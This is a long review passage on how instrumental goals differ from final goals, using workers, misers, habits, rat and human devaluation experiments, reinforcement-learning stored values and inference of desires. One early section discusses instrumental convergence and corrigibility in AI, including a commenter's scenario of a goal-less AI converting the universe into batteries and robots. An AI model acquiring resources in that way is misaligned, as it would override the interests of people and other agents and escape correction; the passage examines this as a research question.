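An end also affects how an agent should pursue the means to it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has to go out to buy cocoa. If the oven melts just after the baker buys the cocoa, or the baker breaks the eggs in the rush to the shop, it matters a great deal, because the cake still needs both. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker doesn't mind. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the rest of the plan harder, while the final, or "terminal", goal of baking the cake has no such constraints.

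The worker's plan has similar limits. Someone who works hard to be promoted should avoid offending the manager or collapsing from exhaustion before the spring. Someone whose only final goal was hard work would have no reason to care about the manager's opinion, except where it affected how much work was available.

Wentworth and Lorell then consider a chef whose only final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that future dishes might need. Because other chefs work there too, he should put leftover eggs where they will expect to find them, or tell the other chefs where the eggs are. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake must therefore also act predictably and keep others informed.

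This bears on a worry in AI safety called "instrumental convergence", that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to acquire the same things, such as money. In a kitchen, these might be clean plates and counter space. A cook whose final goal was a single cake might seize them all. A chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake leaves them for colleagues and wipes down a counter when it is convenient. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles "corrigibility", roughly the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals and avoids interfering with the subgoals that serve almost any end.

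Readers raised several objections when the essay appeared online, including that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. Any two agents who knew they had the same end would want to coordinate and keep each other informed, so the good behaviour doesn't come from the goals being instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, the worker might take credit for a colleague's project if that helped to get the promotion.

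The reader who raised this objection also predicted that an AI without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. The reply in the discussion was that the AI's constraints would stop it from doing so wherever this interfered with other agents' plans. But that depends on whose plans count. One commenter pointed out that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another described a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night, which disturbed no people but probably many squirrels and pigeons.

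Even agents with the same final goal sometimes have to obstruct one another. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops the other chefs from cooking or earning their wages for a while, although the restaurant may do better afterwards. A rule against interfering with other subgoals would prevent the closure. The head chef has to judge the closure by the final goal to see that it is worthwhile.

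An agent could keep a subgoal within limits either by checking each step against its final goal in this way or by following fixed constraints, such as keeping its actions small and reversible. Checking every combination of steps takes a lot of computation, so constraints are attractive when many subgoals are in progress at once. An agent without a final goal has nothing to check against, so it must rely on constraints alone. One commenter doubted that any constraint could permit normal activity without leaving loopholes. Another suggested replacing strict constraints with internal prices, so that a subgoal could use counter space only if that use were worth at least as much as the alternatives.

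The proposal to do without final goals also conflicts with the idea that an instrumental goal depends on a reason. An agent should stop looking for cocoa once it no longer wants the cake. If it never wanted a cake, or anything else for its own sake, it seems to have no reason to look for cocoa. It could take its ends from other people, as a good assistant does, but then its behavior would depend on those ends as well as on the constraints.

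One commenter suggested that the goals could instead form a circle. A video game player kills monsters to gain experience, and gains experience to get better at killing them. The commenter thought that in people such a circle rests on a more basic desire, perhaps for achievement, but that a designer might build an artificial mind without such a desire. The agent would then hold each goal for the sake of another, and as long as it kept them all, it would still have a reason for each.

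## When a means comes to be pursued for its own sake

A video game player can keep pursuing a circle of goals because each goal still serves another. The reluctant worker stays late only to get promoted, so the goal of working hard should end after the promotion, but people in this position often keep working hard.

Workers who stay late to earn a promotion may keep doing so after they get it. Some have come to like the work. Others stay out of habit, without wanting anything from it. A worker might also still value late evenings as much as they learned to before the promotion. A colleague passing the office at eight o'clock would see no difference between these workers, but they would respond differently to changes in their circumstances.

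### When the means becomes desired

Money is the classic example of a means that people come to desire for itself. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is valuable only for what it will buy. But people associate money with everything it buys, and some come to desire it for itself. Mill added that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money might satisfy fade. Such people are happy when they have money and unhappy when they fail to get it.

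A miser who pursues money for its own sake desires it in the narrow sense, because he would still mind losing it even if all his other wants were satisfied. Chappell's prisoner, by contrast, wouldn't mind lacking a hacksaw once he had escaped.

Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to say that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's admissions a "naked and glaring contradiction" of his claim that people desire only pleasure. Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a pile of coins does not seem to be part of either. He might have meant only that owning the coins is pleasant. Either way, the miser's attraction to money no longer depends on spending it.

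In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that most adult motives develop like this, against theories that traced every adult interest to a few instincts. A motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, he wrote, as a tree grows from a seed that no longer nourishes it. He called this "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money. A third is a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

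These cases show that people often like something they first took up for another reason, but they don't show how people came to like it. The student may have found the subject interesting as soon as they studied it properly, in which case the original motive only led them to study it. This problem doesn't arise for Mill's account, because coins have no appeal of their own for the miser to discover.

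Allport also cited experiments, though many of them don't seem to involve desire. In one, a researcher put collodion, an irritating film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making far more cleaning movements than usual. In industrial studies, workers sped up when their employers offered incentives and kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended. This resembles the case of the promoted worker, but Allport attributed it to a habit of working faster.

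The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of this theory. If practised means turn into motives, the most practised ones should be the most powerful, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk does so for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to master the car, but both lose this eagerness once the skill becomes automatic. Science and art can occupy people for life because nobody finishes them. If Allport is right, a promoted worker is more likely to keep wanting a difficult project than a routine monthly report.

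### How an activity takes on the feeling of its goal

*On Means and Ends* summarises a 2004 finding by the experimental psychologists Fishbach, Shah and Kruglanski that people associate a means with the outcome they expect from it, and so feel about the means as they do about the outcome. A worker who looks forward to a promotion should therefore feel somewhat better about the late evenings. For the reluctant worker, this effect must be weaker than the dislike of working late.

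Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, developed this idea into a theory of "means-ends fusion". They define an activity as intrinsically motivating to the degree that a person perceives it as its own end. They list four conditions that help an activity and a goal to fuse:

- The person has often experienced the two together.
- The connection between them is unique.
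- They resemble each other.
- The goal follows the activity immediately.

According to *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, the fusion theory explains intrinsic motivation by how an activity is related to its goal, while some other theories explain it by the activity's content. Under the fusion theory, even dull work could in principle come to be pursued for its own sake.

The worker's case meets these conditions poorly, because the promotion comes once, months later, and doesn't resemble the work on the spreadsheet. A carpenter who sees a joint fit together while cutting it meets them much better. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* similarly describes intrinsic motivation as pursuit that a person can't separate from its benefits, either mentally or in time. It examines the lack of such motivation as one reason many people have abandoned their New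 Year's resolutions by mid-February. The reluctant worker may therefore be more likely to give up before the promotion than to carry on after it.

Fusion also doesn't explain why anyone would keep pursuing a means once the end is gone. *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation* (2025) summarises the theory as holding that a goal can affect how people see an activity only while the goal is active. If so, once the promotion comes, the late evenings should soon lose the appeal it gave them. Mill's miser is different, because his love of money grows while his other desires fade. Feeling that spreads from a goal could start such a change, but it would then have to become independent of the goal. The 2004 finding doesn't show that this happens, because it concerns outcomes that people still expect.

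### Acting from habit

Mill thought that people could also keep pursuing something without desiring it. He wrote that the will begins as an offshoot of desire but that habit may come to control it, so that people continue to do many things they first did for some motive. Sometimes they notice only afterwards what they have done.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who tries to enter his office building through the door he has used for years, though he knows it recently closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he walks to another door. According to most modern accounts, a habit is a response that the surroundings trigger directly. The sight of the building is enough to send the professor towards the old door, whatever he believes about it. In the same way, six o'clock and a lit desk lamp might keep the promoted worker in the office.

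Someone who repeats an action every day may still be doing it for its result, so repetition alone doesn't show that an action is a habit. Adams and Dickinson devised a test for rats that separates the two, known as outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
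2. Away from the lever, the researchers spoil the reward. They either let the rat eat pellets until it is full or make it ill after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The researchers withhold the pellets in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn from new experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without the pellets, it can adjust only by combining its earlier knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new distaste for them.

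After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food that has been spoiled for them than for one they still value, so their pressing depends on what they expect to get. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the spoiled food. Psychologists conclude that the lever and its surroundings now trigger the action directly. Such an action needn't involve a desire for anything. *On Strength of Desires* notes that an animal acting from habit may not represent the value of the reward, or even the reward itself.

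Rats also form habits faster when a reward becomes available after a period of time than when it depends on the number of lever presses. Annual salary reviews are closer to the first arrangement, since one more late evening has almost no effect on the worker's pay.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

If people were like rats in this respect, a winter of working late could turn hard work into a habit. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported such an effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After the researchers devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill of it, those who had trained for three days changed their key-pressing less than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues later tried to produce the effect in five experiments.

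| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the researchers removed the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 trials, or 96 over two days | Took away one earpiece |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials over three days | Announced that some coins would now lose points |
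| Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses in one day | About 8,600 presses over three days | Offered unlimited amounts of one snack |
| Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses in one day | About 11,400 presses over three days | Offered a large extra helping of one snack |

In every experiment, people responded less when the outcome had lost its value, and longer training didn't reliably change this. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74 per cent for the wrist that was now safe and by 2 per cent for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people who had trained most adjusted as well as those who had trained least. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did.

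Some people kept responding for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues note that either a strong habit or weak control over it could explain this. Researchers can't tell which from a test that only counts responses.

The experiments may also have been too short or too unlike the ones with rats. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Rats that can choose between two responses during training remain sensitive to the value of the outcome even after a lot of practice, and most of the human tasks offered such a choice. Tricomi and colleagues had tested people inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to speed up habit formation.

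Four laboratories then repeated the 2009 experiment with more than 300 people, outside a scanner, and registered their analysis in advance. Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), report that none found a significant effect of training. When they combined these results with the earlier studies, they found that people adjusted to the loss of value by 0.54 standard units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance.

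In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues then found that people who reported little emotional stress seemed to act for the outcome at first and out of habit after more training. Those who reported more stress seemed to act out of habit even after moderate training. This pattern would reconcile some of the conflicting results, and it suggests that an anxious worker might form the habit sooner, but it needs testing in a new study.

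Even apparent habits may depend on expected results. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that de Wit and others had used earlier. It found that people whose behaviour looked habitual knew about the outcomes, and that this knowledge could have guided what they did.

The best evidence that people's habits can outlast their purpose comes from everyday life. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. The strength of the habit made no such difference in a meeting room. A taste for popcorn wouldn't explain this, since stale popcorn tastes the same in both places.

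A few days of practice doesn't reliably make people insensitive to what their actions achieve. Habit could also explain why the worker sits back down at six and opens the same files, but not how the worker solves a new problem.

### A stored value that goes out of date

An action can also outlast its purpose because the agent remembers how good it was without remembering why. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, offers a simple model of this. The learner stores a number, V, for each situation, which estimates how much reward will follow from it. If a step brings no reward itself and always leads to the same next state, its value is

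V(step) = γV(next state)

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The equation passes value back from an end to its means, and then to the means to those means.

Since a promotion comes only once, suppose instead that a worker stays late to finish a report and gets a shopping voucher for each report. A voucher is worth 100 to the worker, and γ is 0.9. The finished report then has a value of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the late evening has a value of 0.9 × 90 = 81. An evening at home is worth 30, so the worker stays late.

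Now the shop closes, and the worker knows at once that the vouchers are worthless. A worker who calculates the value of each step from its consequences gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the report and 0 for the late evening, and so doesn't stay late that night. But a worker who relies on stored numbers still has 90 for the report and 81 for the evening, because learning that the vouchers are worthless changes only the number for the voucher.

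Stored numbers change only through experience. Suppose each time the worker goes through a step, that step's number moves halfway towards γ times the current number for the next state.

| Late evenings since the shop closed | V(late evening) | V(finished report) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 90 |
| 1 | 81 | 45 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 5.6 |

On the first evening, the worker finishes a report and gets a useless voucher, so the number for the report falls. The number for the late evening doesn't change until the second night, because the number for the report was still 90 when the worker finished it. The worker stays late four times for nothing before the number for the late evening drops below 30, and a longer chain of steps would delay the correction further.

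The same delay would occur in a devaluation test. A rat that relied on stored values would keep pressing the lever at first, because it had never received a pellet it disliked after doing so. Researchers call this kind of learning "model-free" because it doesn't use a model of what leads to what, whereas "model-based" learning works out the consequences each time. Some have proposed model-free learning as an explanation of habits.

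Stored value differs from a habit in the strict sense. The value is attached to a situation, so it can lead the learner to do something new to reach that situation. If the worker had discovered on the day the shop closed that they could also finish reports on the train, that step would have received a value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, though they had never taken it before and its purpose was already gone. A strict habit, such as a direct link between a desk lamp and typing, couldn't produce a new step like this.

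A stored value is therefore close to the "stray" instrumental desire that Cox said no one had observed. The worker favours finishing reports because reports used to lead to something, and still favours it for a while after losing both the desire for vouchers and the belief that reports lead to anything useful. This is a desire only in the broad sense, since the worker needn't find reports attractive.

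There is little evidence that stored values of this kind explain why people persist. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that measured model-based and model-free learning in the same people. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how much they relied on model-free learning made no difference. A third study, using the coin task, found the same pattern. The model shows how an agent could keep pursuing a means after it stops valuing the end, but so far the human tests have mostly measured how well people work out consequences.

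Roboticists have proposed using similar values in machines. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) suggest that a robot could learn the expected utility of different states through reinforcement learning. They use "desire" for a robot's internal representation of what its designers or users want from it. Some desires are built in, such as keeping the battery charged. Others are learned, including those that a robot generates for itself because they serve other desires. Baldassarre and colleagues say that generating these desires would take powerful and flexible algorithms, because the robot would have to create them from scratch.

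### Telling the explanations apart

An observer should check that the promoted worker's late evenings have no new purpose before applying any of these explanations. The worker may already want the next promotion, or may fear looking lazy in the new post. Allport's businessman, who ruins his health to carry out his plans long after becoming rich, may want to be admired. In such cases hard work is still an ordinary instrumental goal.

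If there is no new purpose, the firm could change the worker's circumstances and see what happens.

| Change | If the worker desires the work | If the work is a habit | If the work has a stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker moves to a new office with a different routine | Finds a way to carry on | Tends to stop, because the old cues have gone | Carries on at first if the same steps are available |
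| The building closes at five | Misses the work and looks for somewhere else to do it | Doesn't miss it | Looks for another way to finish reports at first |
| For several months, the work leads to nothing else that the worker values | Carries on | Carries on while the cues remain | Gradually stops |
| The worker can choose between a hard new project and a routine report | Probably prefers the project, if Allport is right | Drifts into the routine report | Prefers whichever has the higher stored value |

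No single change separates a stored value, a desire and a habit. Several unrewarding months would distinguish the stored value from the other two, and moving the worker to a new office would then help distinguish desire from habit. Closing the building is the most direct test of desire. A worker who had come to love the projects would be disappointed, like the father who wants to see top grades even after a university has admitted his son. A worker who had stayed only out of habit might reach for the desk lamp once or twice at home and then enjoy the free evening.

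Asking the worker is less reliable, because an action can feel automatic to someone who would stop as soon as it became pointless. In the experiment with popcorn and M&Ms, people who trained for three days were more likely to say they had pressed without having to remember to, yet they adjusted to the loss of value as well as the other participants.

The explanations can also apply to different parts of the same evening. A worker might sit down at six out of habit and stay until nine because a project has become interesting. After moving to a new office, this worker might forget to start but would be glad if a colleague brought the project over.

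## What an agent's pursuits reveal about its desires

In the months before any promotion, the colleague who passes the office at eight in the evening similarly can't tell why the worker is still there. The worker may enjoy the projects, want to be promoted, or be under orders to stay. The worker may also stay out of habit, but the colleague can set that explanation aside if the late evenings began only recently.

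### Three explanations for the same evenings

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change one's confidence in an explanation. For an explanation H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the explanation's prior probability, before the observation, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the observation would be if the explanation were true, and P(E) is the observation's overall probability.

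Suppose the colleague gives enjoyment a prior of 0.2, ambition 0.5 and orders 0.3, and that under each explanation the worker would stay late on nine evenings out of ten. The overall probability of seeing the worker on a given evening is then also 0.9, so the probability of ambition after one sighting is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5, the same as before. Twenty more evenings would not change this, because each one multiplies the probabilities of all three explanations by the same number before they are rescaled to sum to 1.

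Watching for longer doesn't resolve disagreements between observers either. A second colleague, who thinks the worker loves the job, might start with probabilities of 0.7 for enjoyment, 0.2 for ambition and 0.1 for orders. After a winter of identical evenings, both colleagues should still hold the probabilities they started with.

This holds only for behaviour that the explanations predict equally well. If someone who enjoyed the work would also come in on Sundays when nobody was looking, then an empty office on Sunday is evidence that the person doesn't enjoy it. To decide between the explanations, the colleagues need a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

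### When the firm freezes promotions

In January the firm announces that it will promote nobody for two years. The worker reads this and starts going home at five. An ambitious worker would probably do this, say with probability 0.8. A worker who enjoyed the projects or was under orders would have little reason to stop working late, so the probability for each is 0.05.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of stopping | Prior × probability | New probability |
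|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the work | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Wants the promotion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.94 |
| Is under orders | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The products in the third column of numbers add up to 0.425, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. The second colleague should raise the probability of ambition from 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence from one evening at home brings the two colleagues' probabilities much closer together than the evidence from a winter of overtime could.

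If the worker had carried on instead, the probability of ambition would have fallen to 0.17. Enjoyment would have risen to 0.33 and orders to 0.50, but their ratio would still be two to three, because the freeze has no bearing on which of them is true. To tell those two apart, the colleague would have to see what the worker did when the manager withdrew the order.

This assumes that the worker knows about the freeze. Suppose the colleague thinks there is only an even chance that the worker has read the announcement, and the worker carries on. An ambitious worker who hadn't read it would carry on as before, so the probability of ambition falls only to 0.38. The same behaviour supports different conclusions about the worker's desires, depending on what the observer thinks the worker believes.

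Stopping also reveals less about enjoyment than it appears to in the table. People can have two motives at once, and a worker who liked the projects a little but liked free evenings more would also go home after the freeze. The colleague can conclude that any liking for the work wasn't enough to keep the worker there. To find out whether the worker liked the projects at all, the colleague could watch which ones the worker chose during office hours, when they no longer took up free evenings.

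### How people tell wanting from intending

Most people sort other people's states of mind into desires and intentions without ever calculating such probabilities. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people do this and proposed that they rely on three things: what the state of mind is about, what part it plays in the other person's reasoning, and how committed that person seems.

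People can want almost anything, but they normally intend only their own actions. Malle and Knobe examined 396 uses of verbs such as "want", "hope", "intend" and "plan" in newspapers and magazines. The words after an intention verb referred to the person who had the intention in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for desire verbs. They also gave 109 students sentences with the verb missing. 94 per cent chose a desire verb when the speaker was serious about someone else being back by midnight, and 82 per cent chose an intention verb when the speaker was serious about being back themselves.

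The second point bears directly on instrumental goals. Malle and Knobe gave another 206 students sentences that presented the same action either as something the person was still considering or as a conclusion the person had drawn from a further aim.

| Situation | Students who chose "want" | Students who chose "plan", "intend" or "decide" |
|---|---|---|
| Carl considers a large donation but knows little about charities | 52% | 43% |
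| Carl would like his relatives to think him generous, and so turns to a large donation | 1% | 97% |
| Beth considers buying high-risk stock but is afraid of losing money | 64% | 30% |
| Beth is short of money, and so turns to high-risk stock | 8% | 89% |

When the donation and the stock purchase were plainly means to something else, hardly any of the students said that Carl "wanted" to donate or that Beth "wanted" to buy the stock. The reluctant worker who denies wanting to work hard therefore seems to be following ordinary usage. However, the students had to pick the single most suitable verb, and "decided" goes naturally after "so". They might still have agreed, if asked, that Beth wanted to buy the stock. The sentences also didn't present either action as unpleasant.

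For the third point, commitment, Malle and Knobe varied how settled a woman's move to Europe seemed. When she had already given notice, 84 per cent of students chose an intention verb. This fell to 41 per cent when the sentence said only that the move would be next year, and to 15 per cent when it was a childhood dream for "some day". They suggest that people look for early investments, opportunities given up, and a willingness to face criticism if the plan falls through. A worker who has hired a babysitter, turned down invitations and told the manager about the plan shows all three signs.

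These signs are good evidence that the worker intends to work hard, but an enthusiast or someone under orders might show them too. Malle and Knobe note that an intention is the best guide to what someone will do on a particular occasion, while a desire helps to explain that action and predict other actions in many different situations. Someone who knows that the worker intends to stay late tonight can predict what the worker will do tonight, but would need to know why the worker stays late to predict what the worker will do after a freeze.

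### How desires and intentions seem from the inside

People also distinguish their own desires from their intentions. In the first study in Perugini and Bagozzi's *The distinction between desires and intentions* (2004), 188 people regarded their desires as harder to carry out than their intentions, less closely connected to particular actions, and directed at a more distant future.

The second study, with 249 people, found that the first of these differences depended on how far away the action was. When it was one or four weeks away, people thought it more feasible if they both desired and intended it than if they only desired it. At four months, the difference disappeared. An observer who asked the worker in October how feasible a spring full of late evenings was might therefore learn little about whether the worker intended it, and asking about this week would be more useful.

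This comparison leaves out the reluctant worker's case, in which someone intends an action without desiring it. Perugini and Bagozzi discuss that case in a chapter from the same year, *An alternative view of pre-volitional processes in decision making*. One of their examples is Janet, who has no desire to attend a lecture but plans to go. Another is a student who wants a good degree but doesn't fancy studying hard. They write that whether the student studies depends on how strong the wish for the degree is compared with the dislike of studying.

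Perugini and Bagozzi hold that such a student's desire for the goal produces a desire to perform an action that the student believes will help, and that this second desire produces the intention to perform it. They compare the desire for the action to what philosophers call an extrinsic desire, which is a desire in the broad sense. Janet presumably does desire to attend the lecture in that sense. People asked how much they "desire" to study could report either how attractive they find studying or how strongly they favour doing it, so researchers would do better to ask about each separately.

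Behaviour is an imperfect guide even to intentions. Perugini and Bagozzi cite a review by Sheeran, covering 82,107 people, in which the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in what people did. Some people who go home at five every day do intend to work hard. Prestwich, Perugini and Hurling (2008) found in *Goal desires moderate intention-behaviour relations* that intentions predict behaviour better when people strongly desire the goal behind them. A worker who keeps to the plan all winter is thus somewhat more likely to want the promotion badly than one who made the same plan and didn't keep to it.

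### When children separate the two

Children start very early to connect what people do with what they want. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment by Woodward in which babies repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy in the old place than when it reached for the same toy in the new place, which suggests that they expected it to reach for the same toy. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the effect. Neither group showed the effect when a mechanical grasping device replaced the hand. Wellman and Woolley found that by the age of two, children can use a character's simple desires to predict what the character will do.

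None of this requires a child to distinguish a desire from an intention, since someone who reaches for a toy normally has both. According to *Children's understanding of intentional vs. non-intentional action* (2008), young children seem to confuse the two, but older children can tell them apart.

In *Preschool children's understanding of the desire and knowledge constraints on intended action*, Joseph and Tager-Flusberg (1999) ran two experiments in which children aged three, four and five judged whether someone had meant to bring about an outcome. In some cases the clue was whether the person wanted the outcome, and in others it was whether the person knew enough to have intended it. All the age groups could use the clue about desire with little difficulty. Only about half of the three- and four-year-olds could use the clue about knowledge, and children didn't master it until after the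 age of five.

The younger children could recognise that someone who hadn't seen something didn't know about it, or had a false belief, before they could use a person's lack of knowledge to judge what the person intended. So their trouble wasn't simply that they couldn't think about ignorance. Working out what someone intends requires considering both what they want and what they believe, and children learn to use the desire first.

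Experiments with children raise the same difficulty as the example of the colleague outside the office. In one common task, an adult tries and fails to do something with an object, and researchers see whether the child completes the action. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* reports that children with autism and typically developing children completed the action equally well, and takes this as evidence that both groups understood the adult's intention. Other researchers have objected that a child could also complete the action after working out only what the adult wanted.

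To separate desire from intention, researchers need cases in which one is satisfied without the other. According to the philosopher John Searle, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, but an intention is satisfied only when the person carries it out. If the firm promotes the worker in January for reasons unconnected with the late evenings, the worker has what they desired but hasn't done what they intended. A child who understood the difference would say that the worker got what they wanted, but not in the way they had planned.

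### Inferring desires from movement

Computer scientists have tried to automate this kind of inference under the name "machine theory of mind". In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer simulated pedestrians' desires, beliefs and destinations from their movements alone.

The simulated town has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as getting food, studying and exercising. At the start of a journey, an agent picks a category according to its preferences. It then picks a destination in that category, leaving out any it believes are closed, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. Every destination is open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

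False beliefs can make an agent's goal a misleading guide to its preferences. Suppose an agent who wants food would normally choose the first of four cafés with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.2, and the third and fourth with probability 0.1 each. If it falsely believes the first is closed, it chooses the second with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. An observer who saw it walk past the first café to the second, and didn't know about this belief, would conclude that it preferred the second.

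Doering and colleagues' network estimates such beliefs by comparing ten of the agent's earlier journeys with its five most recent ones. If the agent used to visit a place often and has stopped, it may believe the place is closed. The network then predicts the goal using only the path so far and its estimates of the agent's preferences and beliefs. Because these estimates are explicit, a researcher can change one and see how the prediction changes. The network had access to the agents' true preferences and beliefs during training, but not in the tests.

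The researchers compared it with five other methods. The table shows the percentage of journeys for which each method picked the right destination out of 24, when agents had patterns of false belief that hadn't occurred in training.

| Method | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent has visited each place | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Neural network with the current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 |
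| Neural network that also has earlier journeys | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| The same network, also trained to estimate preferences and beliefs | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| Doering and colleagues' network | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| Bayesian method that knows how agents choose routes | 34.0 | 94.4 |

The Bayesian method works much like the colleague's calculation. It starts with how often the agent has visited each place and treats every step as evidence about where the agent is heading. Its high score for complete paths depends on prior knowledge that agents take nearly direct routes. The method can correctly identify the café as the agent's goal without establishing whether the agent preferred it or settled for it.

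The new network does not reliably outperform the other neural networks. In further training runs with the usual small number of false beliefs in the training data, the version that didn't have to predict through explicit estimates was right 25.3 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for the new network. With more false beliefs in the data, the two were about equally accurate. Doering and colleagues therefore put more weight on being able to edit the network's estimates than on its accuracy.

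Replacing an agent's estimated preferences with those of an agent interested only in another category raised the predicted probability of that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Editing the agent's beliefs to mark its actual destination as closed had a much smaller effect, lowering that destination's predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. The result for familiar agents was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard after the researchers allowed for repeated journeys by the same agent.

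Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing preferences made it considerably worse. One reason is that agents believed few of the 24 places were closed, at most five and sometimes none. The network judged 76 per cent of individual beliefs correctly, but always guessing that an agent believed a place was open would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. However, the network identified some false beliefs, which guessing this way would never have done.

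A harder test was whether the edited network could predict what a simulated agent with the new belief or preference would do. The network's first choice matched the agent's in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions. The agent's choice was among the network's top five in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, which is well above chance.

Unlike the reluctant worker, these agents always pursue an instance of something they desire. An agent that settles for its second café still wants food, and the second café provides it. No agent in the simulation goes somewhere unattractive because the visit will help it get something else.

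Such visits would be common in real data. Doering and colleagues suggest that researchers who lack information about people's actual desires could treat the places people visit as "revealed preference". By that standard, a patient who sees the dentist every month desires dental treatment, and the reluctant worker strongly desires to be at the office in the evening. To avoid these mistakes, a system would also need to represent people's beliefs about how to get what they want. If someone stops at a cash machine only on the way to cafés that don't take cards, the best explanation is that the person wants lunch and believes they need cash to buy it.

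### If a desire is a tendency to act

Some philosophers would deny that the observer can make this kind of mistake. Van Rooy's *Some analyses of pro-attitudes* describes a "pragmatic or functional conception" of desire, on which a person desires something if and only if they tend to behave in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. On this widely held theory, the worker does desire to work hard, so anyone who has noticed the worker's tendency to do so has noticed the desire.

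This view is attractive because it explains how we can know about other people's desires at all. It also accounts for desires that people pursue on the basis of false beliefs. Suppose a worker stays late, believing that this leads to promotion, but the firm secretly promotes by seniority. Staying late won't help, but it would if the worker's belief were true, so the worker still counts as desiring promotion.

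Taken literally, though, the definition counts too much as desired. It includes the worker's fatigue, because the worker's behaviour tends to cause fatigue and the worker believes that it will. Van Rooy treats the definition as a constraint that leaves room for several more exact theories, which give different results for the worker. Suppose the worker believes that promotion is impossible without hard work but isn't sure that hard work will lead to it. The worker likes promotion with hard work best, then neither, then hard work without promotion.

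On the simplest theory that van Rooy considers, a person desires whatever is true in all the best outcomes they believe possible. The best outcome here includes hard work and fatigue, so the worker desires both. Under a stricter test proposed by the linguist Irene Heim, a person desires something only if, for every situation they believe possible, the most similar outcome with it is better than the most similar one without it. Hard work fails this test because the worker believes it might not bring promotion, in which case it would be better not to do it.

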